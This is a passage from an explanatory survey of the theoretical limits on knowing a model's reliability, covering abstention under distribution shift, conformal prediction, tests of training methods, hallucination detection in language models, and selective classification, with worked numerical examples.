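The guarantee is that the system rarely gives a wrong answer on the new source and rarely abstains on the old one. Its abstention rate on the new source can have no fixed limit, because the two sources may have nothing in common. That rate is at most the abstention rate on the old source plus the statistical distance between the sources, which ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never overlap.

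Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. With a million labelled training examples and a million unlabelled new ones, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that the system gives a wrong answer on at most 3.1% of new inputs and abstains on at most 1.5% of old ones. For a large model with a VC dimension of ten million, even looser limits of 10% and 5% require nearly a trillion examples of each kind.

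Step 2 can also take too much computation. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, prove that it requires only a method that can learn when just one of the two labels is unreliable, and that no weaker method is enough. Even so, the task appears to be intractable for rules as simple as "*a* and *b* and not *c*", since an efficient method would solve a problem that researchers had failed to solve for decades. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that accepting or rejecting a whole batch of new inputs is no easier than judging each one, unless one makes assumptions about the training source. Efficient methods exist under such assumptions, and *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends them to broad classes of problems where the output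 is a number, without assuming anything about the new source.

Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstention can burden some groups more than others. They note that a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces might abstain mostly on dark-skinned ones, and they recommend collecting more varied training data instead.

### Telling a harmful change from a harmless one

A hospital that monitors its model over time may notice that the scans have changed without knowing whether the change matters. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled data can be compatible with both a harmless drift and contamination by another source. Suppose a detector scores how strange each scan looks and uses a cutoff that flags 5% of familiar scans, but one month it flags 14.5%. Strange-looking scans may have become more common among the hospital's usual patients.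 Alternatively, the usual patients may be unchanged, while 10% of scans now come from another source and score just like the strangest familiar ones. All of that 10% would be flagged, along with 5% of the remaining 90%, for the same total of 14.5%. The scores are distributed identically in both cases, so no rule for adjusting the cutoff from unlabelled scans alone can be right in both.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) notes that many existing methods for finding harmful changes without labels lack a solid theoretical basis. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues propose reproducing the observed change in older data with known labels and testing the model there. This requires the hospital to know what changed, and a different mix of patients can look the same as a fault in the software that prepares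 the data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tracks the model's average error over time and limits the probability of a false alarm.

A modest number of labelled examples can establish a model's accuracy on new inputs, which unlabelled data alone cannot do. Checking the model's outputs against correct labels for 400 randomly chosen scans from the second hospital would give its accuracy there to within four or five percentage points, enough to tell 83% from 72%.

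## Can a model know how reliable it is on one particular input?

Even if every future scan comes from the same source as the training data, a model's average error rate does not show how far to trust it on a particular scan. A test can put an upper limit on the average even if it finds no errors. Suppose a hospital tests the model on 300 new scans, picked at random from its intake, and the model gets them all right. A model with an error rate of 1% would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of doing this, and a worse model would have a smaller chance. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. If the model makes three mistakes, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

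This guarantee is distribution-free, so it holds whatever process generates the data, provided the examples are independent draws from it. Vovk (2012) remarks in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that researchers have found such estimates surprisingly hard to beat.

### Intervals with a guaranteed average

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with an interval or a set of possible answers. Its guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the interval or set contains the true answer. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. A common version, split conformal prediction, could achieve 90% coverage as follows:

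1. Train a model on some of the available patient records, using any method.
2. Have the model predict the outcomes of 99 other patients, and note the size of each error.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 6 mmHg, the usual unit of blood pressure.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg.

If the new patient and the 99 old ones come from the same source, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true outcome. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, although the interval will be wide. The cutoff covers 90 of the 99 old errors, or 90.9%, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain the small excess as a correction for estimating the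 error rate from a finite sample. With only nine old errors, no finite interval can guarantee 95% coverage, so the method returns an infinite one.

The same method works for X-rays. It scores each possible answer, giving higher scores to answers to which the model assigns a lower probability, and keeps every answer that scores below the cutoff. Keeping both "fracture" and "no fracture" amounts to abstaining.

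The 90% is an average over possible groups of old patients as well as over new patients, so a hospital that calibrates once may happen to use a group that gives lower coverage. A bound in Vovk's paper implies that, with 1,000 old patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that its true coverage is at least 86%.

### What the average can hide

Suppose a tenth of patients are under 25, and their intervals contain the true outcome only 60% of the time. If coverage is 93.3% for everyone else, overall coverage is still 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3% = 90%. It would also be 90% if the young patients' intervals were always wrong and everyone else's were always right.

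Average coverage still limits how common such failures can be. Colombo (2026) proves in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that if the overall failure rate is at most α, then for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With 90% coverage overall, at most a quarter of inputs can have coverage below 60%, because a larger share would alone push the overall failure rate above 10%. The theorem does not identify those inputs.

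A patient would presumably prefer conditional coverage, or 90% coverage for people with exactly their measurements. No useful distribution-free method can provide this for every patient if the measurements vary continuously. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk proved versions of this result. As Barber and colleagues state it, any method with distribution-free conditional coverage must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

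Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. It starts with one possible set of measurements, *x*, that has zero probability of appearing in the records. It then compares our world with a second that is the same except at *x*, where the outcome is equally likely to be any number between minus one million and plus one million. The two worlds produce the same records, so the method behaves the same way in both. In the second world, 90% coverage at *x* requires an interval at least 1.8 million units long on average, so the method must give an equally long one in ours. The same argument works for a billion or any larger number, so no finite average length is enough.

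Vovk's version requires coverage only at almost every input, so the proof changes the outcomes throughout a small region rather than at a single point. The region is so small that the records very probably contain nobody from it.

For questions with a fixed list of answers, Tibshirani and colleagues show that a method with conditional coverage produces sets no smaller, on average, than those of a method that ignores the input and lists every answer 90% of the time and no answer the other 10%. For the X-ray question, which has two possible answers, the average set would contain at least 1.8 answers. The proof does not use self-reference or assume limited computing power, so neither a larger model nor a larger but still finite set of records would remove the problem.

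The theorem has an exception for inputs that recur. If many patients give identical answers to a short questionnaire, a hospital can calibrate on those patients alone. The exception doesn't help with digital scans, because although the number of possible scans is finite, two patients practically never have identical ones. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies the cases in between, where the difficulty depends on the "effective support size", roughly the number of different inputs that account for nearly all of the probability.

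### The chance of being right on one input

For a yes-or-no question, a doctor might instead want to know the probability that the model is right about this scan. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, examines whether data can narrow such a probability down to a short interval. The requirement is weaker than before, because the interval only has to contain the true probability for 90% of inputs on average. Even so, if inputs never recur, the average width of a distribution-free interval has a lower limit that does not shrink as the data grow. Barber's formula gives these limits when the probability is the same for every input:

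| True probability of being right | Minimum average width of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90 percentage points |
| 80% | 75 percentage points |
| 95% | 25 percentage points |
| 99% | 5 percentage points |

Suppose a model is right on 80% of scans. It might have an 80% chance of being right on every scan, or it might be certain to be right on four-fifths of possible scans and certain to be wrong on the rest, with no discernible pattern to which are which. Each scan appears only once, so the records look the same either way. An interval for the chance that the model is right on a particular scan cannot stay close to 80% if it has to be valid in both cases, because in the second case the true chance is either 0 or 100%.

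The theorem implies that, without further assumptions, no one can show that a model's stated confidence is close to the true probability for individual inputs. It doesn't rule out calibrated confidence, since a model that reports 80% confidence on every scan is calibrated in both cases.

The median outcome for patients with particular measurements is similarly hard to estimate. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) shows that an interval can cover this median without assumptions. But any interval that does so with 90% probability must also contain the individual patient's outcome with at least 90% probability. It therefore cannot be much narrower than an interval for the outcome itself, however many records there are.

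### Weaker guarantees

Barber and colleagues consider the compromise of requiring 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The total failure rate is then at most 0.5%, so even if all the failures fall in one such group, its failure rate is at most 5%. They prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better.

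The difficulty comes from the word "every". If no two patients have the same measurements, then the patients who turn out to have extreme outcomes also form a group that one could, in principle, pick out by listing their measurements. The method must cover 95% of that group too, so it needs intervals wide enough for extreme outcomes. Barber and colleagues call these intervals extremely wide, but how much wider they are depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors follow a bell curve, 99.5% intervals are only 43% wider than 95% ones. If errors are occasionally huge, the difference can be much larger.

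Guarantees are easier for groups chosen in advance. Vovk's method calibrates separately for each group, such as men and women or different age bands. It can also group patients by the true answer, so that the sets include "fracture" for at least 95% of the scans that show one. Each group needs at least 19 earlier patients for a finite interval at 95% coverage. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, which would require about 19,500 patients even if the patients were spread evenly among them.

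The groups may also overlap. Barber and colleagues find a cutoff for each sufficiently large group and give a new patient the largest cutoff of any group they belong to. Whether this gives useful intervals depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups. If the groups are all the balls of inputs within some distance of a central point, their VC dimension is *d* + 1, where *d* is the number of measurements per patient. The method therefore works well with a handful of measurements and thousands of patients. But for million-pixel scans and fewer than about half a million examples, no method can improve on the crude solution, at least under a slightly stronger form of the guarantee.

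One version of the method in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) averages the failure rate over a neighbourhood around each possible patient, giving more weight to the most similar people. It then limits the L^k norm of these rates across neighbourhoods, which is found by raising each rate to the power *k*, averaging, and taking the *k*th root. With *k* = 2 this is the root mean square, which gives large failure rates extra weight. Keeping it at 10% means that at most 6.25% of neighbourhoods can have a failure rate above 40%, whereas a plain average of 10% would allow up to 25%.

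This guarantee is exact for a finite number of records and needs no assumptions about their source. In Lee and Ren's experiments, the intervals were similar to ordinary conformal ones when the ordinary ones already worked well across different kinds of patient. But the guarantee applies to neighbourhoods, so it can hold even if the intervals fail for a few people within one. Smaller neighbourhoods would reveal more of these failures but contain fewer records.

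### What assumptions can restore

Conditional coverage is possible if one knows enough about how outcomes depend on inputs. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of the measurements plus noise that follows the same bell curve for every patient. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook regression interval then has exactly the stated coverage at every input, even one that matches no patient in the records. This works because only a few numbers are unknown, and every patient's record helps to estimate them.

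A weaker assumption is smoothness, meaning that patients with similar measurements have similar ranges of outcomes. A method can then learn about one patient from others nearby. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) shows that, with *n* old patients and *d* measurements, the error in coverage at a particular input shrinks in proportion to

((log *n*)/*n*)^(*s*/(2*s* + *d*)),

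where a larger *s* means greater smoothness. If *s* = 1 and the logarithm is ignored, halving the error takes 16 times as many patients with two measurements, but about four million times as many with twenty. Even a correct assumption may therefore be of little use for scans, unless a few features summarise what matters in them.

Data alone cannot confirm that a pattern is smooth, because any finite set of records that fits a smooth pattern also fits one with a sudden jump between two recorded patients. A method also cannot start with a cautious assumption and relax it once the data look smooth. Barber cites a 1997 theorem by Low showing that an interval at a given input cannot take full advantage of a smoother pattern if it must also be valid for rough ones. Partial adaptation is possible if the interval only has to be right at most inputs.

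A hospital can still look for failures. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to predict where the intervals will miss the true value. If its predictions on new cases are better than a constant forecast of 90% coverage, then coverage is not 90% everywhere. If they aren't, coverage may be 90% everywhere, or the second model may have been too weak or had too little data.

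Estimates of how much coverage varies between inputs need similar care, because chance can inflate them. Colombo estimates coverage at each input from its nearest neighbours and reports a variance of about 0.007 on a standard set of small images, with target coverage of 95%. But the method uses only about eight neighbours per image. With so few, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006 even if coverage were the same for every image.

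### Predicting the performance of a retrained model

The test with 300 scans evaluates one trained model, not the training method, which might produce a worse model from another set of scans. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, define a training method's error as the average error of the models it produces from random training sets of size *n*. They ask how well a black-box test can judge this error with *N* labelled examples in total. Such a test may run the training method any number of times, on real or invented data, and study the resulting models, but it cannot analyse the training code.

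Suppose the test must have at most a 5% chance of approving a method whose error is at or above some threshold τ. For a perfect method, when *N* is large and the worst possible model would always be wrong, the chance of approval is at most about

5% × (1/(1 − τ))^(*N*/*n*).

If τ is 50% and *N* is only slightly larger than *n*, this is 10%, so the test would usually fail to show that a perfect method is better than guessing.

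To see why, suppose a training method normally produces a perfect model, but produces one that is always wrong if the training set contains a certain rare kind of example. If half of all training sets of size *n* contain one, the method's error is 50%. But about half of the time, the *N* available examples contain none, and the test then gets the same results as it would from a perfect method. If the test approved perfect methods more than 10% of the time, it would approve the flawed one more than 5% of the time. Running the method on invented data does not help, because there are infinitely many possible examples and the test has no information about which kind triggers the flaw.

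More data makes such a flaw easier to detect, but strict thresholds require a lot of it. To have a good chance of certifying that a method's error is below 1%, *N* must be about 300 times *n*. This is the same 300 as in the first test, but it now counts whole training sets instead of scans. Luo and Barber show that a simple test is nearly optimal. It divides the data into separate batches, trains a model on all but one example in each, and tests the model on the example left out. Cross-validation, which reuses the same data to train and test several models, cannot do much better without assumptions.

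A model is stable if its errors change little when one training example is removed. Luo and Barber prove that stability does not help unless it is so strong that different training sets produce models with nearly the same error. Kim and Barber showed earlier that black-box tests also have limited ability to establish stability. Choosing the better of two training methods is equally hard.

A system that predicts how well it will perform after retraining on data not yet collected faces the same problem. If its developers already use nearly all their data to train one version, *N* is close to *n*, and no black-box test can give a strong assumption-free guarantee about the next version. The system's record on earlier retrainings is useful evidence, but ten retrainings on separate data provide only ten trials. A system that can read its own training code could go beyond black-box tests, but Luo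 and Barber note that modern training methods may be too complex to analyse theoretically.

These limits apply to predictions made before retraining. Once the new model exists, its developers can test it directly on 300 fresh examples and decide whether to release it based on the result instead of the old model's forecast.

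## Can a language model learn to tell its true statements from its false ones?

The developers of an X-ray model can compare its answers with known diagnoses. But a language model learns mostly from text that seldom marks which statements are false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether true statements alone, however many, could ever be enough to detect that a generator such as a language model sometimes makes false ones.

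### Learning from true statements only

In their model, each possible world has a "language", the set of all statements that would be true in it. The detector has a list of languages that includes the actual world's, but it isn't told which one that is. An opponent shows it true statements one at a time, in any order and with or without repeats, and must eventually show every true statement. The detector can also check whether a given statement belongs to a given language, or whether the generator can produce it. After each new statement, it guesses whether everything the generator can produce is true. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if it cannot tell when it has reached that point.

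Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and each language consists of all the multiples of some number. If the true statements are the even numbers, a generator of multiples of 4 produces only true statements, but a generator of multiples of 3 also produces false ones. The detector can calculate the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. After 12 this is 12, after 12 and 18 it is 6, and after 12, 18 and 8 it is 2, where it stays because every later number is even. The detector then checks more and more of the generator's possible outputs, and eventually finds an odd one if there is one. Detection is therefore possible for this collection of languages, which Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give as an example where it is impossible.

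The method identifies the truth in the limit, a notion that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. The learner guesses a language after each example, and from some point on its guess is right and never changes. The learner can't confirm that it has reached that point. If it has seen only 12 and 18, for instance, the truth might well be the multiples of 6, but it can't be sure.

Detection does fail for another simple collection. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that either all of them are true or exactly one is false, and that the generator can produce every one. The opponent withholds statement 1 and shows the others in turn. If statement 1 is false, the generator sometimes errs, so a successful detector must eventually guess that it does. As soon as the detector guesses this, the opponent shows statement 1 and withholds the next statement that has not yet appeared. By repeating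 this, the opponent eventually shows every statement. All of them are therefore true and the generator never errs, yet the detector has guessed infinitely often that it does.

Dana Angluin found in 1980 exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify. Each language in the collection needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller language inside it also contains. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 is enough, because any language that contains 6 also contains all multiples of 6. The language in which everything is true has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of statements, another language contains every statement except one outside that set.

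The main theorem of Karbasi and colleagues is that detection is possible for exactly the same collections as identification. One half is easy, since a learner that has identified the truth can compare the generator's outputs with it. For the other half, suppose we have a working detector and want to identify the truth:

1. After *t* examples, take the first *t* languages on the list and cross out any that lacks one of the examples.
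2. Run the detector on each remaining language, as if that language were the output of a generator.
3. Name the first language that the detector clears.

Step 1 removes any language that lacks a true statement once that statement appears. If a language contains every true statement but also some false ones, the detector eventually rejects it. Only finitely many languages come before the true one on the list, so from some point on the true one is the first to pass.

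Angluin's condition always holds for a finite list of languages. If we consider only statements of up to a thousand characters, there are finitely many statements and therefore finitely many languages, so detection is possible in principle. But the detector might first have to read nearly every true statement within that limit.

### Adding labelled falsehoods

Detection becomes possible if the opponent must eventually show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues prove this for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can form a numbered list. The detector reports that the generator hallucinates if the generator can produce any of the statements labelled false so far, and otherwise reports that it doesn't. It therefore never flags a generator that makes no errors, and it flags any other generator once a falsehood that generator can produce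 has appeared with its label.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. The support is limited because their detector only looks statements up among the labelled examples and does not generalise from them. To detect hallucination, it needs a label for a falsehood that the generator can produce, and human raters can label only a tiny share of all possible falsehoods. Until it has such a label, its report that the generator does not hallucinate is weak evidence.

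In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a weaker signal. Their learner sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one in each pair is true, but not which one. With error-free data, a learner can identify fewer collections from such pairs than from true statements. For example, if two possible worlds have no truths in common, a single true statement shows which one is actual, but pairs that each contain one truth from each world are consistent with both.

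Mistakes in the data can reverse this. If exactly one statement is false, every correct pair contains it, so it eventually becomes the statement missing from the fewest pairs, as long as only finitely many pairs are mistaken. A learner that sees only supposedly true statements can fail after a single mistake, because the opponent can show it every statement, including the false one.

### A verdict on the whole generator

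The detector's verdict covers everything the generator could produce, so one possible falsehood among a trillion truths is enough for a verdict of hallucination. This makes the verdict uninteresting for ordinary language models, because no detector is needed to reach it. As Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, such models commonly give every string of words some probability above zero, so they can in principle produce every falsehood.

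For a single statement, detection in the limit is easy even without labelled falsehoods. The detector can call the statement false until it appears among the true ones, and true from then on. Its answer for any given statement is eventually right, whatever the collection. The method works poorly in practice because it treats every truth the detector has not yet read as false. But it shows that the impossibility theorem concerns a guarantee over all of a generator's outputs, which is closer to self-certification than to self-assessment.

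Producing true statements can also be easier than detecting false ones. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, an algorithm that sees only true statements can eventually produce only new true statements. No detector can handle the collection in the example with at most one false statement, but a generator can always output the statement numbered one higher than the highest seen so far. It makes no more mistakes once it has seen a statement numbered above the false one.

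Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the algorithm keep making mistakes forever and limit only how often it makes them. For example, errors at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stop, but their share of all steps shrinks to zero. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some collections allow an error rate of zero in this sense, although no algorithm for them ever stops making errors. For every rate above zero, such as 30%, there is also a collection whose lowest achievable error rate is that rate.

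If any infinite set of statements could be the truth, then in the worst case an algorithm never produces a true statement. An opponent can wait for each output and decide that it is false, while continuing to show the algorithm other statements as true.

An algorithm can also have a low error rate even if many of its distinct statements are false. If it repeats each new true statement nine times and then outputs a new false one once, its error rate is 10%, but half of its distinct statements are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study algorithms that are not allowed to repeat statements. They find that, for every possible minimum error rate, there is still a collection with that minimum.

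These minimum rates arise only for uncountable collections, which contain too many languages to put in a numbered list. All the worlds with a finite description form a countable collection, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result applies to those if their languages are infinite. The 2026 theorems are therefore no evidence that actual language models must err at some fixed rate. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result does not limit how long the algorithm may take to stop making errors, and the algorithm may produce only a vanishing share of the truths. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later raised that share to one half for every countable collection.

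### From classifying statements to generating them

None of this gives an error rate for a model trained on a finite amount of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by using a language model as a classifier. They study base models, which have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate the text it reads. They assume that this text contains no errors.

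Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| members. In a test that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", half of the examples come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a response if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Let err be the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong. Then

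err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between how often the model generates a response that the classifier accepts and how often the training source does.

The proof adds up two kinds of mistake:

- **Errors accepted.** The model generates each of these with a probability above 1/|E|. The share of all errors that the classifier accepts is therefore no more than the probability that the model generates an accepted error.
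- **Valid text rejected.** The share of valid text that the classifier rejects is within δ of the probability that the model generates a rejected response. Some of these responses are errors. The rest are valid, and their total probability is at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

Each kind of example makes up half of the test, so the two shares add up to 2 × err_iiv. The accepted and rejected errors together are all the errors the model generates, so 2 × err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the inequality above. Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to models that respond to prompts, where |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and |E| is the smallest number of erroneous ones.

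Suppose the prompt asks for the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", but writers in the training source always give the date. If the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every response. It is wrong about all the valid examples and none of the errors, so err_iiv is one half. It accepts nothing that the model or the source produces, so δ is zero. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

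If the model instead always replies "I don't know", err_iiv is still one half, because the classifier rejects the right date. But the classifier now accepts every response the model generates and none that the source generates, so δ is 1. The bound then falls below zero, so it no longer implies any errors.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it rewards imitation. If a model generates the accepted responses less often than the training source does, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 would improve the fit to the training text. Pretraining therefore favours this adjustment in any model that can make it. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but imitates its source badly.

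The same approach covers errors caused by a weak model rather than missing facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider how it would complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and the same sentence beginning with "He". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same predictions for each and must be wrong at least half of the time on average. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem.

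### Facts that appear only once

Some facts are arbitrary, meaning no pattern connects them. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help you work out another person's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model with a small δ has an error rate at least about as high as the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday is stated only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

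Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday statements. Forty famous people appear 20 times each, and another 200 people appear once each. The people who appear once account for 20% of the statements, although they make up five-sixths of the people. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not mention the person it describes. This suggests that about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people who have not appeared yet. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the source will therefore give birthdays for such people in about 20% of its birthday statements, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

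The errors therefore concern people who never appear in the training text. A model could memorise the birthdays of people who appear once, and their number serves only to estimate how many others never appear.

The exact theorem says that, with *N* training examples and a once-only share of *s*, there is at least a 99% probability that

err ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

For birthdays with *s* = 20% and δ = 0, this guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% with a million examples and at least 18.0% with 100 million. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient method that, with 100 million examples, very probably gives a model with δ = 0 and an error rate of at most 20.1%.

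Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version for models without prompts or "I don't know" replies. They call a model calibrated if the information it generates with a probability of about *z* appears, on average, in a share *z* of naturally occurring text. This definition describes how often a model writes a statement, not how confident it is that the statement is true. A model that replies "I don't know" and adds that its best guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right may be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense but fail Kalai and Vempala's definition. Despite their paper's title, reporting its confidence honestly does not force a model to hallucinate.

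The theorem also allows for a model that can tell exactly which of its statements are guesses. In the birthday example, a program could do this by checking each name against a stored list of everyone in its training text. It would still write wrong dates if its only goal was to imitate the text. Kalai and Vempala similarly argue that even an ideal superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately.

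They find no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. They expect most publications to appear several times in a large body of text, so the theorem doesn't explain why language models invent article titles. Models also invent the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers use in their own programs. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that, for five models, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Public registries list the real packages, so a program can catch most of these inventions by looking up each name.

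### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a model that never hallucinates. Such a model could look up the answers to a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

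The two sides define hallucination differently. For Xu and colleagues, a computable model hallucinates whenever its output differs from that of a computable function that gives the correct output for every input. A diagonal argument then shows that every such model fails to match some such function. Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods. A wrong birthday is a hallucination under both definitions, but "I don't know" is a hallucination only under Xu and colleagues' definition, and only when the function requires a different output. Under that definition, the program with the list and the calculator hallucinates on almost every question, although it never states anything false.

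Kalai and colleagues' definition is more relevant to someone who can look the answer up elsewhere, because a wrong date may mislead them but an abstention does not. Xu and colleagues' definition fits a system that has to answer everything, which is also the kind the consistent reasoning paradox is about. Even for such a system, their theorem is only a worst-case result.

Kalai and colleagues' example proves that a language model can avoid falsehoods, but not that it can do so and remain useful. Under their theorem, a model that avoids falsehoods must have a large δ if its training text contains many arbitrary facts, so its developers have to make it depart from that text. Developers usually do this in post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Kalai and Vempala note that after post-training, OpenAI's GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions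 but hallucinated less. This fits their theory, although they acknowledge that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration.

Post-trained models still guess, which Kalai and colleagues attribute largely to tests that give no credit for "I don't know". A better scoring rule would make it worthwhile to abstain, but the model would also have to recognise when to do so. When asked for an unfamiliar person's birthday, it may only need to notice that it doesn't recognise the name. A mistake in a long argument about familiar things may come with no such sign.

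## How much must a system abstain to avoid errors?

How often a system should reply "I don't know" depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A confidence threshold *t* expresses this as a score. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*), so an error costs 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

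*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 at *t* = 0.75 but −1 at *t* = 0.9.

The policy of answering when *p* is at least *t*, and abstaining otherwise, is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 on character recognition. The three systems in the first section each got seven out of ten questions right, so at *t* = 0.75 answering everything would score each of them 7 − 9 = −2. System A, which was 70% confident every time, abstains throughout and scores 0. System B answers only the five questions on which it was 80% confident, gets four right and one wrong, and scores 1. System C was at least 90% confident every time, so it answers everything and scores −2, although a cutoff of 92% would have given it 7 points.

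El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note that Chow dealt with cases where the probabilities are fully known. A learner has only examples, which cannot establish the probability of being right on an individual input without further assumptions. Learning theorists therefore often assume that the right answers follow a rule from a known class, and ask how much a learner must abstain while working out which rule it is.

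### Answering only where all consistent rules agree

Rivest and Sloan's *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988) describes learners that produce a program with three outputs, "yes", "no" and "I don't know". The program must never output a wrong "yes" or "no". Always abstaining would satisfy this, so the learner must also, with high probability, produce a program that abstains on only a small share of new cases, whatever source they come from.

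Suppose a metal part breaks if the load on it exceeds an unknown limit. In tests, the heaviest load a part held was 412 kg and the lightest load that broke one was 431 kg. The limit could be anywhere between these loads, so the learner abstains in that range. It can safely answer "holds" up to 412 kg and "breaks" from 431 kg.

After 99 tests, this learner abstains on at most 2% of new loads on average. A new load falls in the gap only if, among the 99 tested loads and itself, it is the heaviest that a part would hold or the lightest that would break one. All 100 loads come from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the new one, and the chance that the new load is one of those two is at most 2 in 100.

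The same method works for any class of rules, with the learner answering only where all the rules that fit the examples agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no error-free learner can answer more often. If a learner answers where two of these rules disagree, its answer contradicts one of them, and it will be wrong if that rule is the true one.

Avoiding errors entirely can take far more examples than making them rare. For a class of 1,000 rules and 100,000 examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound guarantees with 99% confidence that the error-free learner abstains on at most 0.7% of new cases. By the standard bound, a learner that always answers, using any rule that fits the examples, errs on at most about 0.012% of them. The bound on abstentions grows in proportion to the number of rules, while the bound on errors grows only with the logarithm of that number. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the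 faster growth is unavoidable for some classes.

Rivest and Sloan were concerned with rules too complicated to learn in one go, such as who counts as a dependant for tax purposes. A teacher splits the rule into lessons, such as "is my child or my parent" and "is under 19 or in college", and the learner keeps a list of every candidate that fits each lesson. In later lessons it uses only examples on which the candidates from earlier lessons agree, so uncertainty about one part of the rule never causes an error in the whole. The finished program might abstain on an underage great-great-great-granddaughter, but it would not misclassify her.

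### When no number of examples is enough

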